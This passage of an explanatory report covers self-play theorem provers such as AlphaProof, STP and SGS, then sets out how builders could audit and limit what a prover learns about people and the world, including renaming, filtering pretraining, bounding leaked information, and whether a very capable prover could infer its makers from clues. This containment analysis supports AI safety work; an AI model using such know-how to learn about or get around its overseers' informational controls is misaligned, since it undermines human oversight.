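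Geometry is a favourable subject for automated proof. Wu's method can in principle settle any statement made up of geometric equations, whereas no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Even within geometry, AlphaGeometry 2 can't express 12% of IMO problems, including inequalities and problems about n points for arbitrary n. A proof for every n usually requires induction, but the system's engine reasons about one figure at a time.

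Firoiu and colleagues had already met part of this difficulty, since their generator covered very little of number theory. For the other subjects at the 2024 olympiad, DeepMind used AlphaProof instead of extending AlphaGeometry. It left plane geometry to AlphaGeometry 2 because, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Lean's library lacked some of the necessary concepts, such as inscribed circles.

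Trinh and colleagues expect that building a strong engine for another subject would take deep expertise in it. Covering all of mathematics this way would require many such engines, and the experts who wrote them would supply much of the mathematics themselves.

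## What changes when self-play starts from a pretrained model

Outside geometry, the strongest systems that learn from their own proofs start from pretrained language models. The best known is DeepMind's AlphaProof, often described as AlphaZero for mathematics. Two later systems from Stanford University, STP and SGS, also have a conjecturer that learns, so they are closer to full self-play. All three had a lot of human help before they began training on their own proofs, so it takes some work to tell which of their abilities came from that training.

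### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It needed far more formal problems than people had written, so its developers used autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. They adapted Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problem statements from English into Lean, as DeepMind's Thomas Hubert explained in a briefing covered by Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports 80 million formal statements, which would average 80 per problem.

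Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Suppose a problem says that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive number x, and the translation leaves out "positive". The formal statement is false, since x = −1 gives −2, but finding the counterexample is still useful practice.

From there, the loop is much like rlCoP's but runs in Lean. According to *DeepMind's latest*, a news report on the project, the network has a few billion parameters. It received a reward for each statement it proved or disproved and a penalty for each step, which favours short proofs. Training continued for weeks before the 2024 olympiad.

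### Practising on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains after it receives the problem. It works on millions of variants of that problem and learns from the ones it solves, a method that *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* calls test-time RL (reinforcement learning). A variant might restrict the problem to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit, according to examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in an interview and Rute (2024) relayed on the Lean community's forum.

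One of the 2024 problems shows how this could help. It asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only such pair is a = b = 1. The hard part is thinking to look at remainders after division by ab + 1.

The variant with b = 1 is much easier. Its two numbers are aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. If n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1. If n is even, aⁿ + 1 is 2 more than a multiple of a + 1, so the greatest common divisor is at most 2. It can be the same in both cases only if a + 1 is at most 2, which means a = 1. The divisor a + 1 is ab + 1 with b = 1, so a prover that has learned to divide by a + 1 in the variant is more likely to try ab + 1 in the full problem.

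### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind reports that the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

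People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Some problems also asked for an answer, such as the pair (1, 1), so the prover needed a candidate answer before it had anything to prove. According to a passage from the AlphaProof paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread started by Wieser (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of candidates, guided by hand-written examples. The right answer was among them every time. People and a general language model therefore prepared the formal statements, and AlphaProof did the proving.

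Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped to mark the solutions, was impressed that the system could find non-obvious constructions. David Silver of DeepMind said at the time that such systems could solve problems that challenge the best young mathematicians, but not open research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a later DeepMind agent that can use AlphaProof as a tool. It solved nine of the 353 problems it tried from those left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years. The agent also coordinates several other AI components, so these results are only partly due to AlphaProof.

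### Is it AlphaGo or AlphaZero?

Some commentators think AlphaProof has more in common with AlphaGo, which began with human games, than with AlphaZero. DeepMind started with a pretrained network and trained it on the human-written proofs in Lean's library before the main loop began. AlphaProof's practice problems also came from people. People tend to set problems they can solve with techniques they know, so solving a million such problems teaches a prover many of those techniques. Teodoro Calonge, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), describes the system as pretrained models with a layer added to adapt them to the task.

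Others reply that the million problems came without solutions. AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself, like a Go player who studies positions from real games without seeing the next move. But the choice of positions still matters a great deal. AlphaZero started each game from the empty board. If it had instead practised on boards where every point was black, white or empty at random, it would have played real games much worse. Mathematics has no such starting point, so DeepMind took its problems from people.

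The reply is right about the problems but doesn't address the pretrained network or the human proofs in Lean's library. AlphaProof received all five human inputs, so its starting point resembles AlphaGo's, although the way it improved resembles AlphaZero. Some of what it learned doesn't look like imitation. Its proof of the hardest olympiad problem works through a long series of cases, whereas human solutions first establish some general facts about the function in the problem.

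It is unclear whether DeepMind could now train AlphaProof without starting from human data, as it did with AlphaGo Zero. Researchers often use imitation to start reinforcement learning and later find they don't need it. A Go program that plays at random still makes legal moves and finishes games with a winner. AlphaProof, however, writes its steps in Lean, and Lample and colleagues expected that a random network would never write a valid step this way. Removing the pretraining would therefore mean changing the environment as well, perhaps to one with a finite list of moves, like Peano.

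### STP and barely provable statements

AlphaProof writes its own problems only as variants of a problem that people have given it. STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) writes new problems throughout its training, and Dong and Ma (2025) explain why this is necessary. In one of their experiments, a model had proved 11.4% of a large problem set, and only 131 of its 2.5 million attempts on the rest succeeded. Training on 131 proofs hardly changes a model, so the next round goes no better.

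In STP, the same language model acts as conjecturer and prover. It learns to conjecture from human-written libraries. Dong and Ma looked for pairs of theorems in the same file whose proofs use the same lemma. They gave the model the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, and trained it to write the second theorem, so it learned what a mathematician might state next.

Self-play then repeats these steps:

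1. The conjecturer receives a statement that the model has already proved, along with a lemma from the proof, and writes a related conjecture.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture, and 32 at each unproved statement in the problem set.
3. The proof assistant checks the attempts, and the prover trains on correct proofs of statements that it proved less than half the time.
4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover could barely prove, which means it succeeded at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.

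With 32 attempts, a barely provable conjecture is one with between one and eight successes. As in Minimo, an impossible conjecture earns nothing.

Three more rules are meant to keep the conjectures sensible. The proof of a conjecture must use the lemma the conjecturer received, which keeps the conjecture on topic. An elegance filter divides the length of the shortest known proof by the length of the conjecture and discards the conjectures with the lowest 20% of scores. A conjecture of 40 symbols with a proof of 120 scores 3, while one of 200 symbols with a proof of 60 scores 0.3 and would probably be discarded. The filter removes many padded conjectures, but it could also remove a good theorem with a long statement. Finally, the system gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements as a group. Without this rule, the conjecturer might settle on one subject, such as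 inequalities.

The main run used Lean and lasted 48 rounds. The model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, totaling 51.3 billion tokens. By the end, it had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 statements translated automatically from ordinary mathematics. The previous best result, from the ordinary loop without a conjecturer, was 13.2%.

The 28.5% figure understates how well STP did, because many of the translations are false or leave out an assumption. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements by hand and found only seven that could be proved. If that share is typical, about 54% of the whole set is provable, and STP had proved roughly half of that. The sample is small, though, and they estimate the provable share at anywhere from 39% to 69%.

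STP also did better on benchmarks. It started from a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had also improved the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the two methods can be compared.

| Problems solved with 3,200 attempts each | Starting model | After DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | After STP |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (mostly school competitions) | 53.3% | 54.9% | 65.0% |
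| ProofNet (university mathematics) | 21.0% | 22.0% | 23.9% |

STP's practice problems included the validation sets of these two benchmarks. Without them, it was still ahead, scoring 61.1% and 23.1%. The gain in university mathematics is small in either case, perhaps because LeanWorkbook contains little of it.

The conjectures vary in quality. One takes a statement about the sum of a particular infinite series and correctly replaces a constant with a variable. Another, based on the fact that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, is that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma say nobody would put this statement in a problem set, but they think it may help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory.

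### Why long runs stall

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) tests whether self-play keeps working over a long run. Training used a fixed set of 3,323 problems, again translated automatically into Lean, for about 200 rounds. The method, self-guided self-play (SGS), adds a third role, the guide, which scores the conjecturer's problems for quality. All three roles start from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

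For each target problem that the prover hasn't solved, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related one. The prover then makes eight attempts at it. If the prover solves it in a fraction s of its attempts, the difficulty reward is 1 − s, except that problems it never solves and the easiest 30% earn nothing. The guide, a frozen copy of the language model, gives a second score between 0 and 1. A problem scores well if it is related to its target, has a simple conclusion and contains no unnecessary assumptions. The conjecturer's reward is the product of the two, as in these invented examples:

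| Problem | Solved | Difficulty reward | Guide's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and relevant | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Convoluted | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| Clear but too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Without the guide, the convoluted problem would earn the most. Roughly this happened when Bailey and colleagues removed it. After about 4 million generated outputs, the conjecturer began to write long conclusions with many alternatives joined by "or". Eventually over 80% of its problems had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as in the targets. Such a conclusion is true if any one of its alternatives is true, so a conjecturer can easily write one that is provable but awkward.

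Without the guide, the prover solved far more conjectures but fewer targets. Anyone choosing between the two systems by the number of solved conjectures alone would therefore have picked the worse one.

To compare long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share R of targets solved after C generated outputs:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the share at the start, M is the point where the curve is halfway up, and B controls how steeply it rises. A is the ceiling the run would approach if it went on forever.

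| Version | Result on the 3,323 targets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The baseline |
| Conjecturer that never sees the targets, no guide | No better than the baseline |
| Conjecturer that sees the targets but never trains | Better than the baseline |
| Conjecturer that sees the targets and trains, no guide | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Full system | Ceiling of 67.1%, about 7% higher than the baseline's |

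The guide raised the ceiling by only 1.6 percentage points, and that estimate can vary by about 1.1% depending on which data the fit includes. Showing the conjecturer the unsolved problems made a bigger difference. The guide may matter more in longer runs, since the conjecturer's problems were still getting worse without it.

The untrained conjecturer is similar to the fixed Gemini model that writes problem variants in AlphaProof's method for contest problems. In this experiment, the prover soon mastered everything the conjecturer tended to write and then had little new to practise on. That might matter less for AlphaProof, which uses a more capable conjecturer and focuses on one problem at a time.

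Long runs can also stall because some common training methods make the prover's output less and less varied. A prover that writes nearly the same proof every time will solve a problem in all eight attempts or in none, and either result gives the conjecturer no reward. When Bailey and colleagues used one such method, CISPO, the conjecturer stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone. They avoided this by training the prover only on problems that it solved in at most half its attempts.

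With enough practice, the small SGS model solved more of the target problems than a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters. But the large model had four attempts at each problem and no training on them, while the small one had up to 1,600 attempts over 200 rounds. Still, SGS solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. These figures are all for problems the system practised on, so they show that self-play can help with a chosen set of hard problems but don't measure how well the prover would do on new ones.

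### A theory of when self-play keeps growing

Chen and Li derive conditions under which a prover and a conjecturer will keep proving more theorems. They treat all theorems as points in a graph, where a line joins two theorems if every prover of the kind under study has about the same chance of proving either one. The conjecturer starts from a known theorem and moves along a line to a neighbour.

Suppose training gives the prover at least a 60% chance of proving each theorem it has studied, and its chances on neighbouring theorems differ by at most 30 percentage points. The prover then has at least a 30% chance of proving an unfamiliar neighbour of a studied theorem, so it needs at most about three attempts on average. Training on the new proof raises that chance to at least 60%, which gives the prover at least a 30% chance of proving the neighbour's own neighbours.

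How fast this spreads depends on the shape of the graph. Chen and Li's connectivity condition requires that, for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed fraction of the set's connections lead out of it. In a graph that branches like a tree, with four neighbours for each theorem, slightly more than half of a connected set's connections lead outside, however large the set is. If the theorems form a single chain, a connected set has only two connections leading outside, one at each end, so the fraction shrinks towards zero as the set grows. A conjecturer that goes from e · g² = g² to e · g³ = g³ and so on is moving along a chain like this.

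If the condition holds with a fraction 1/κ, the guaranteed number of theorems after t rounds is a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

where ε is the share of its training theorems that the prover fails to master. For the branching graph, κ is 2. If ε is 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round, or 27-fold in 20 rounds. If ε is more than 12.5%, the formula no longer guarantees any growth.

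A prover can learn more theorems without learning a wider range of ideas. Chen and Li measure diversity by counting the theorems within a few steps of those the prover knows, since it might be able to prove these with a little extra reasoning. Number and diversity grow together when the connectivity condition holds, but the number can grow with little gain in diversity when the graph consists of dense clusters with few connections between them. One cluster might contain thousands of similar arithmetic exercises, and a prover could keep learning new ones for a long time without reaching another subject.

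Suppose each theorem has 999 neighbours in its own cluster and four in others. A conjecturer that picks a neighbour at random leaves the cluster about once in 250 steps. Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that chooses based on where a short random walk from each neighbour would lead. The 999 neighbours all lead to much the same places, so the method treats them as roughly one option among five. They prove that, for a certain regular kind of clustered graph, this conjecturer leaves the cluster in about four steps out of five.

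So far this is only theory, and it omits some important parts of real self-play. Its conjecturer doesn't adjust to how difficult theorems are for the current prover. The conjecturer also works from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to get "X implies Z".

### Which assumptions a network from scratch might fail

Chen and Li give pretrained language models as an example of a suitable class of provers. They assume that the system starts with some theorems and their proofs, that training works given enough examples, that the prover does about equally well on neighbouring theorems, and that the conjecturer can find those theorems.

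A network with random weights can get its first proofs by random play and hindsight relabeling, at least where there are few legal moves, but it may need many more examples than a pretrained network before training works well. In geometry, where examples were almost unlimited, a pretrained network lost its initial advantage after enough training, so the main effect of pretraining could be to reduce the amount of training needed.

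The assumption about neighbouring theorems is more doubtful. In one of Chen and Li's examples, the task is to find a whole number z for which gᶻ equals a given element h of a group. Multiplying h by g changes the answer to z + 1. A prover that knows this trick can turn either problem into the other, so it will do about equally well on both. A network that hasn't learned the trick might find one answer by luck and miss the other. Two theorems count as neighbours only if every prover in the class does about equally well on both, so fewer pairs will qualify if the class includes half-trained networks. The graph could then lose so many connections that the connectivity condition fails as well.

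Finding related theorems also takes some knowledge. Minimo's software ensured that its conjectures were grammatical, but not that they were true or related to anything the prover had just learned. STP's conjecturer had learned which theorems are related from thousands of files written by people.

### Syntax, plausible steps and taste

| Human input | AlphaProof | STP, in Lean | SGS |
|---|---|---|---|
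| Statements | About a million problems, in 80 million formal versions | About 89,000, plus two small sets | 3,323 |
| Proofs | Those in Lean's library | Those in Lean's library | None added; the starting model had already trained on Lean proofs |
| Library | Lean's | Lean's | Lean's |
| Tactics or solvers | Lean's | Lean's | Lean's, except one that often caused endless loops |
| Pretrained weights | A language model | A DeepSeek model trained to write Lean proofs | A later DeepSeek model of the same kind |

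Knowledge of syntax is the easiest part of pretraining to replace. A builder who starts from random weights can use constrained decoding instead, as in Minimo. Even the pretrained models' knowledge of syntax is incomplete. When SGS began, its conjecturer produced a problem in a usable format only 51.5% of the time, despite DeepSeek's extensive training in Lean. The guide did little better until Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples written by another language model.

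A pretrained model also favors plausible proof steps from the start. STP's starting model already solved 50.4% of miniF2F with 128 attempts per problem, and self-play raised this to 61.2%. Most of the ability therefore existed before STP's self-play, although some of it came from DeepSeek's own rounds of proving and retraining. rlCoP and the HOL Light prover learned to choose good steps without pretraining, but they only had to choose from lists of possible moves.

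Taste in problems is harder to replace because a proof checker can't supply it. STP's conjecturer learned it from the order of theorems in human-written files, and the guide in SGS got it partly from the researchers, who found flaws in the conjectures from a long trial run and rewrote the guide's instructions to score conjectures with those flaws lower. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the most difficult targets, since which problems help will change as the prover improves.

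*CompassPlay* (2026) proposes a reward that might not need a judge, and tests it on the same 3,323 problems. It compares how practice on a conjecture would change the prover's weights with how training on a known proof of a related target would change them. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A system that started from random weights could calculate this too, since the calculation needs only a prover and some verified proofs. However, the reward favours conjectures that help with target theorems chosen by people.

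## Checking what the training setup reveals about people and the world

A prover that starts from random weights has never read a newspaper, but it may still learn something about people from the library, the problems and the software they give it. If knowledge of the world, or of the system's makers, reaches a prover through training material that should be purely formal, this is called leakage. A builder can check for it in five steps:

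1. List everything that people supplied, including training settings and any messages the prover receives.
2. For each item, work out what a reader who knew only mathematics could infer from it.
3. Remove or replace whatever the prover can do without, and train a small version to see how much strength this costs.
4. Compress what is left. The compressed size limits how much information people can have supplied.
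5. Test the trained prover for knowledge it shouldn't have.

The second and third steps go through the five human inputs.

| Human input | What a learner might infer | Remedy | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Authors' names, everyday words, facts about computers | Delete comments, rename everything, drop unneeded definitions | Small, if the prover can read the definitions |
| Statements | What people find worth proving; numbers from daily life | Generate new statements | Often large outside geometry |
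| Proofs | How people reason | Have the prover find its own | More computing time |
| Tactics or solvers | Which methods people rely on; the English in error messages | Simpler moves; number codes for messages | Longer proofs; nothing for the codes |
| Pretrained weights | Almost anything in the training text | Random weights, or filtered text | Far more practice |

### Names and comments

Comments are the easiest to remove. According to the Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines*, a Mathlib file should begin with a copyright notice, a list of authors and a description in English. A network that read these files as text could learn that people exist, have names and own copyrights. Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof, so a builder can delete them all without losing any theorems.

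Names are more useful to a prover. *Passport* (Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues, 2022) describes a prover for the proof assistant Coq that uses names and proved 29% more theorems than the best of three older provers, which made little or no use of them. Many names follow conventions that help a network. For example, Coq users tend to call the first item of a list "hd" and the rest "tl", which makes a list easier to recognize. Even the names of the folders and files that contained a definition helped.

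But Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues (2024), in *Graph2Tac*, found that a Coq prover did slightly better without names. Their network represents the definition of each new concept as a graph and computes a numerical description from it, which raised the share of test theorems proved from 17.4% to 26.1%. The results probably differ because names substitute for definitions, so a prover that can read a definition doesn't need the name as a hint to its meaning. *An Ensemble Approach for Automated Theorem Proving* (2023) gives a theoretical argument for leaving names out. Consistent renaming doesn't change what a theory means, so a network that relies on names may be learning accidental associations.

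In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) tested pretrained models on 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, replacing the names with increasingly random strings. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer theorems after the renaming. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant loss, but all five models took longer to answer. Partly scrambled names sometimes did more harm than completely random ones, which suggests that someone building a prover should rename everything or nothing. These models had learned the usual names beforehand, so a prover that had never seen them would probably lose less performance.

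Renaming symbols removes the words but leaves the concepts, which is why Olšák and colleagues' network could guess most symbols' names without seeing them. This is harmless for a concept like addition, but it matters more for a calendar or a computer, which could reveal something about people and the world.

### What a bare statement can still reveal

The Lean community's *Birthday Problem* is a formal version of the familiar fact that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Without names or comments, the theorem is about functions from one finite set to another. With 365 possible outputs, fewer than half of all functions on 23 inputs give every input a different output, while more than half do on 22 inputs.

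This no longer mentions people or days, but it still contains the number 365, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 365 to 364 or 366. A reader who knew only mathematics could infer that 365 matters to somebody. One such number reveals very little, but a large collection of contest problems would contain many more, such as 52 for playing cards, 64 for the squares of a chessboard and 7 for the days of the week. Translating the problems into a formal language removes their stories but usually keeps these numbers.

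In this case, the remedy has almost no downside. The proof relies on a general formula for the number of such functions, so a builder can keep the formula and drop the special case. Replacing numbers at random is riskier, because it can make a true statement false.

Definitions can reveal more about the world than theorems do. The Lean Language Reference includes a definition for the word size of the current computer, which is either 32 or 64 bits, and others for whether the computer runs Windows or macOS. A prover would learn from reading them that there are at least two kinds of computer, and if it could also run them, it would learn which kind it was using. A prover of pure mathematics needs none of these definitions, so a builder can remove them along with anything else the target theorems don't depend on. A prover for software or machines would need some similar definitions.

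A library's choice of theorems is the hardest part to clean of information about people. Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people value is a small part of all formal mathematics. In their model, the number of possible deductions grows exponentially with length, but the number of valuable ones grows only as a power of the length. Suppose there are 2ⁿ theorems of length n and people would value n³ of them. At length 50, that is 125,000 out of about 10¹⁵. Learning that a theorem is one of the valued ones narrows the possibilities by a factor of 9 billion, or 33 bits of information about human taste.

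A prover that looked for compression in its own proofs, as Bengio and Whitammer suggest, would already have some of this information, so only the rest is specific to people.

A builder who wants to hide even what the choice of theorems reveals must generate new statements. Rewriting each human theorem in an equivalent form keeps the same choice of theorems, and it can also change how often a prover succeeds. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) made small changes to formal problems, such as reordering the arguments or applying elementary algebra. Language-model provers that nearly always solved one version sometimes almost never solved the other. Splitting the attempts among several versions of a problem reduced this sensitivity to wording. The sensitivity should also be smaller for provers like TacticZero, which choose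 one tactic at a time from the current goals, because different wordings often lead to the same goals after a step or two.

Generating entirely new statements avoids relying on people's choice of what to prove, but the prover then loses a curriculum that people developed over centuries. Geometry is the only subject where generated problems have clearly been good enough.

### Proofs, tactics and messages

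Human proofs mostly reveal how people reason. A prover can often learn without them, as the HOL Light prover did with only a small loss in performance.

Tactics contain similar information in a more concentrated form, since people write them for steps they need often. They can also return error messages in English, and a prover that receives these messages is training on a small amount of ordinary language. A builder can avoid this by replacing each type of message with a number.

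Time limits on searches are an easily overlooked way for information about the hardware to enter the training data. How far a search gets in ten seconds depends on the speed of the computer and what else is running on it. Limiting the number of steps instead of the time removes this information.

### What filtering can do for pretrained weights

Starting from random weights is the surest way to keep out knowledge that comes from text. Some builders will want pretraining anyway, because so far it has helped a great deal outside geometry. They could pretrain on text with everything about the world removed.

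In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for one narrow subject, biology that might be relevant to weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

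The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each answer separately, and they were about as good as an unfiltered model at everything else. After O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps, the models still did worse on that subject than an unfiltered model. Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it tend to fail within a few hundred steps of further training, and even training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid one of them.

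For a prover, this is good evidence that it's better never to supply a fact than to try to remove it later. But O'Brien and colleagues removed one topic and kept the rest of the internet. A builder who wants no world knowledge has to keep one topic and remove everything else, so filtering mistakes add up. Suppose 1% of a 10-billion-token collection of mathematical text is about something else, and a filter catches 99% of that. A million tokens still get through, about as much text as seven or eight novels.

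The filtered models also did well on questions about the subject removed from their training data when they were given a passage that contained the answer. So a prover's access to world knowledge depends on what it receives in use as well as in training. For example, a user who pastes an English explanation into a problem supplies some of the knowledge the builder removed.

Adding false information is no substitute for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write misleading versions of the biology documents and mixed them into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the models learned the vocabulary even from wrong documents.

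### An upper limit on what people supplied

This kind of audit can miss leaks because it depends on someone recognizing them, for example by noticing that 365 is the number of days in a year. A cruder method puts a limit on total leakage, including kinds nobody has thought of.

Let D be everything people supply, including the training program and its settings, and let R be the random numbers used in training. A computer calculates the finished weights W from D and R. If the random numbers have nothing to do with the world, the weights can't contain more information about it than D does, and D can't contain more than its own length after compression:

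information in W about the world ≤ information in D about the world ≤ compressed size of D

The second inequality holds on average for any lossless compression method. The whole argument assumes that no other information gets in, such as the timing of a search.

This limit doesn't apply to mathematical knowledge, which a prover can work out for itself. Similarly, AlphaZero's trained network is far larger than the program that produced it, but all the chess knowledge in it follows from the rules. A prover can't work out facts about the world this way because they don't follow from any axioms.

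| What people supply | Approximate size before compression |
|---|---|
| The three axioms in Ota and colleagues' system | Under 100 characters |
| A full page of axioms | 3 kilobytes |
| Mathlib's source files | 100 megabytes |
| The web text in Polu and colleagues' pretraining | 1 terabyte |

The figure for Mathlib combines the length given on Lean's website, nearly two million lines, with an assumed 50 characters per line. A complete export, which spells out every proof in full, takes up 5.9 gigabytes and 112 million lines, according to *Test "mathlib"*, part of the Lean kernel arena's comparison of proof checkers. But anyone with the source files and a copy of Lean can recreate the export, so the relevant size is that of the source files plus Lean itself.

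If the source files compress to a quarter of their size, the limit on what Mathlib could reveal about people and the world is around 25 megabytes. Well over a hundred books would fit in that space, so the limit offers little reassurance. Most of the 25 megabytes is certainly mathematics, but the compressed size doesn't measure how much isn't. A page of axioms could reveal at most a page of information about humanity, even if every character were part of a coded message.

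The limit also has to include the training program, which would usually be much longer than the axioms. A few thousand lines of code might come to 100 kilobytes, though very little of that is likely to end up in the weights as knowledge about people, because the prover never reads the code.

### Learning about data that nobody supplied

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system with almost no human input can still do something useful with human material.

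The training setup has two networks, both trained from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, in which every string of instructions runs without an error. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store all data. The learner sees only the output and tries to predict each byte from the ones before it. For example, a program might print 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the learner improves by picking up the pattern.

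As in theorem proving, it is hard to reward the generator for the right kind of problem. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that are hard to predict, but the hardest are random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They settled on a reward much like CompassPlay's, which is high when training on a sequence would push the learner's weights strongly along the line of its recent progress. The generator soon found programs for recognizable mathematics, including the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. None of 164 million randomly written programs produced them.

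Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real data. They measured the bits it needed per byte, where 8 is what a blind guess would need and lower is better. These are results for small networks with a million parameters:

| Test data | After training on random programs | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Proofs from Metamath's library | 7.39 | 3.38 |
| Programs written in C | 7.92 | 4.16 |
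| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Neither network had trained on any text, photographs or DNA. Larger networks and longer self-play gave better predictions, and the improvement followed a regular curve:

L = E + A / Cᵅ

L is the number of bits per byte, C is the amount of computing, and E is a floor that L can't get below with more self-play. For web text, α is 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the gap between L and E.

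The learner still had no facts about the world. Suppose it is given an English article in which "the" has already appeared several times. After the next "th", it can predict "e" because it has learned from self-play that sequences tend to repeat. The article itself supplies the information that "e" follows "th". Predicting repetition also works for a melody or a stretch of DNA, which is why one network improved on all of them. On web text, the small learner did worse than a fixed table of how often each character occurs in English, which would need roughly 4.5 bits per byte.

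Cowsik and colleagues distinguish between universal structure, which many kinds of data share, and contingent information, which depends on a particular world. Only computing power limits how much universal structure self-play can produce. Contingent information has to come from the world, and its absence raises the floor E. This agrees with the upper limit, since the whole setup is short.

A little information about the world entered the training setup when the researchers chose four settings, such as the learning rate, by checking which values gave the best predictions of web text and DNA. If they picked each setting from eight options, their choices supplied 12 bits for each size of network. That is far too little to contain facts about people, but an auditor should still list it. The researchers also tried several rewards before choosing one.

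The learner handled unfamiliar material well, which is the worrying part for a safety argument. After seeing about eight examples of number pairs with their sums, it began to add new pairs correctly, without any change to its weights. Cowsik and colleagues also started ordinary training from a self-play network. It needed 320 million tokens of audio to reach its final level, while a network that started with random weights needed 496 million.

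A system trained without human data can still be well prepared to learn from such data later. Someone who argues that a prover is harmless because it has never seen text assumes both that it knows nothing about people and that it couldn't learn about them quickly. Excluding human data from training supports only the first assumption.

It is unclear how far this applies to provers. The learner trained on the output of every sort of program, which is much broader than proofs in one logic. Training on random programs gave poor results on most of the same data, so the choice of training material matters a lot. Predicting the text of a Metamath proof is also a different task from finding one. The networks were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters.

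### Could a prover infer the world from mathematics?

People disagree about how much such a prover could work out about the world from the remaining clues. Some think pure mathematics contains far too few. The axioms of arithmetic would be the same in any universe, so nobody can deduce from them that there is a physical world, let alone what is in it. People who hold this view might also allow computer programs in the training data, if someone first removed variable names and other references to real things.

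Others reply that a real prover has access to more than axioms. It might learn about its makers from its own code, as Bob warns in Yudkowsky's dialogue, or from the problem set, since someone chose and ordered the problems for some purpose.

People who trust the prover to stay ignorant of people and the world imagine a system at most slightly better than a brilliant mathematician. Their critics have a vastly more intelligent system in mind, and they don't want safety to depend on guesses about what it would fail to notice.

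When people supply very little information, the information limit makes this difference unimportant. A prover given only a page of axioms could study mathematical descriptions of countless possible worlds, including ours, but it could not tell which one was real. It might guess that something had built it, since problems keep arriving, but it could work out hardly anything about its makers.

With Mathlib, the answer does depend on intelligence. Suppose a reasoner has narrowed the possible worlds to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely candidates. In principle, 1,000 bits (125 bytes) of perfect clues would identify the right one, and Mathlib, at 25 megabytes compressed, could easily contain that much. But the reasoner would have to recognize scattered numbers like 365 as clues and find a way to search an astronomical number of candidates. A human mathematician with no experience of the world would surely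 fail. Nobody knows whether a machine could be intelligent enough to succeed.

The argument about the prover's own code is easier to answer. A network doesn't automatically have access to the program that runs it, just as people can't inspect their own neurons by thinking. It would get that information only if somebody included the code in its problems, which could happen in a plan like Hobson's, which involves proving theorems about AI programs.

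### Testing a trained prover

A prover that reads only formal statements can't answer questions about the world as a language model can, so a tester has to look for such knowledge indirectly.

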